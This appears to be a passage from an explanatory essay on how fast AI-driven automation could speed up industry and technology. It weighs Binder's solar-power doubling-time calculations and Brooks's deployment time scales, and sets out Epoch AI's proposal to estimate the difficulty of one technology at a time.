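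Damon Binder, who has a doctorate in physics, has done the most detailed calculations. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses American industrial data to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year without further breakthroughs. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder then examines how much difference better technology could make, starting with energy because everything else needs it.

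The key quantity is the energy payback time, or how long a power system must run to produce the energy used to build it. For today's large solar farms it is about a year, partly because manufacturers make the panels to last 25 years. Binder designs a system to last one year instead, with very thin panels, storage for the night and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. Building it takes about 900,000 joules for each watt of average output. A watt is one joule per second, so the system's energy payback time is about 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days.

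The factories that make the system take energy to build as well. In a fast-growing economy most factories are new and have not yet made much, so each panel has to carry a larger share of its factory's energy. If the economy grows at a rate of λ per day, the payback time rises to 10.4 + 154λ days. The fastest possible growth rate is one divided by the payback time, which means that

λ × (10.4 + 154λ) = 1

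and λ is about 0.054 per day. The system could therefore double every 13 days. Allowing for the time it takes to process materials and build the factories makes it 16. Across four designs, and with up to twelve days of transport delay at every link in the supply chain, Binder's doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

The arithmetic holds up, and a payback time of weeks violates no physical law. Most of what the estimate leaves out is the kind of work described in the earlier cases. Binder assumes abundant robot labour and allows for decades of engineering advances. The thin panels use perovskites, light-absorbing crystals that nobody yet manufactures in the required form at the necessary scale. The calculation assumes that perovskites have already gone from a good laboratory cell to reliable mass production, the kind of step that took two decades for the yttrium tape.

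Binder also says that robots, vehicles and chips need longer supply chains than solar panels do and might hold growth back more. Reserves of caesium and iodine would run out at around 100 trillion watts, a few doublings from today's power use, though seawater contains more iodine and other panel designs might avoid caesium. The economy would also have to shift to mainly building machines. An earlier part of the same series finds that, with existing production methods, energy output could not double within two years of full automation and would need roughly four.

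The estimate is best read as an upper limit on the speed of copying a technology that already works. The limit is surprisingly high, which undercuts the common assumption that heavy industry must always take decades to grow. It does not include the time needed to build the first working version.

### Brooks on experiments and deployment

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people make bad forecasts because they confuse processes that run at different speeds. New research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and some take much longer. Hype comes and goes much faster. A well-engineered software product takes 20 years or more to reach mass use, and hardware takes longer. Technologies that reshaped an economy have taken over 50 years of continuous deployment to do so.

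Self-driving cars are one of Brooks's examples of slow adoption. In 1987 he saw a talk about a car that had driven itself on a freeway near Munich, and in 2012 he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's taxis. Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars. Electric motors also spread slowly through factories.

Brooks's figure for software looks too slow for AI itself. Nearly half of the scientists in the Google and MIT survey use AI every day, less than four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But a scientist can start using a chatbot without anyone's permission, and reorganising a laboratory or a company around it takes longer. When a reader suggested that the cycles are getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always think this time is different. His warning is fair, but the large-sample studies cannot show whether lags have changed,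 so the question remains open.

The disagreement with Binder is about who does the work and who buys the product. In Brooks's examples, people had to learn new methods, old equipment had to wear out and millions of customers had to change their minds. In Binder's economy, robots supply the labour and much of the output goes into building more robots and power stations, so fewer customers need persuading. Such an economy could also build new factories without waiting for old ones to wear out. If robots become that capable, Brooks's 50 years will be a poor guide to how fast industry can grow. Until then, it is a better guide than Binder's two weeks, and even afterwards it will remain relevant to anything that patients, drivers or regulators have to accept.

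### One technology at a time

We can learn little about a particular machine from averages or speed limits, so Epoch AI proposes estimating the difficulty of one technology at a time, in three steps. The first is to define the technology concretely. A self-replicating space probe, for example, would have to land in another star system, copy itself from local materials and launch the copies onwards at a large fraction of the speed of light. The second step is to state what the AI can do, including how many copies of it are running, how fast they work and what physical equipment they control. The third is to estimate how much time or what resources they would need to develop the technology.

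Epoch AI prefers this to forecasts of economic growth, because an economy ten times faster might not include the technologies that matter most. It names Binder's work on solar power as the only public example it can think of that combines detailed engineering with explicit assumptions about AI.

Epoch AI argues that even if nobody can predict what a superintelligent system would do, it is useful to consider what a billion AIs could do if they merely matched the best human experts. Anything they could build within a few years, a billion smarter AIs could build too. When they could not build something, the analysis at least identifies the step that greater intelligence would have to get around.

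Epoch AI cites past successes in response to others who object that such studies never work. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid fuels could take a rocket into space and gunpowder could not, 41 years before any rocket got there. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it picked successes. Tsiolkovsky's equation also showed only that spaceflight was possible and which fuels would work, not how long it would take. The proposal's third step requires estimating a time, which is harder.

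The method should work best where physics sets a minimum time for some of the steps. An estimate for a fusion power station, for instance, would have to include testing the reactor wall. If the wall must survive five years of neutrons, a test at normal intensity takes five years, even with an AI that thinks a hundred times faster than people. A neutron source five times as intense might cut the test to one year, if the damage builds up in the same way at the higher rate. AI could speed up the design of that source, but the estimate would also have to include the time to build it.
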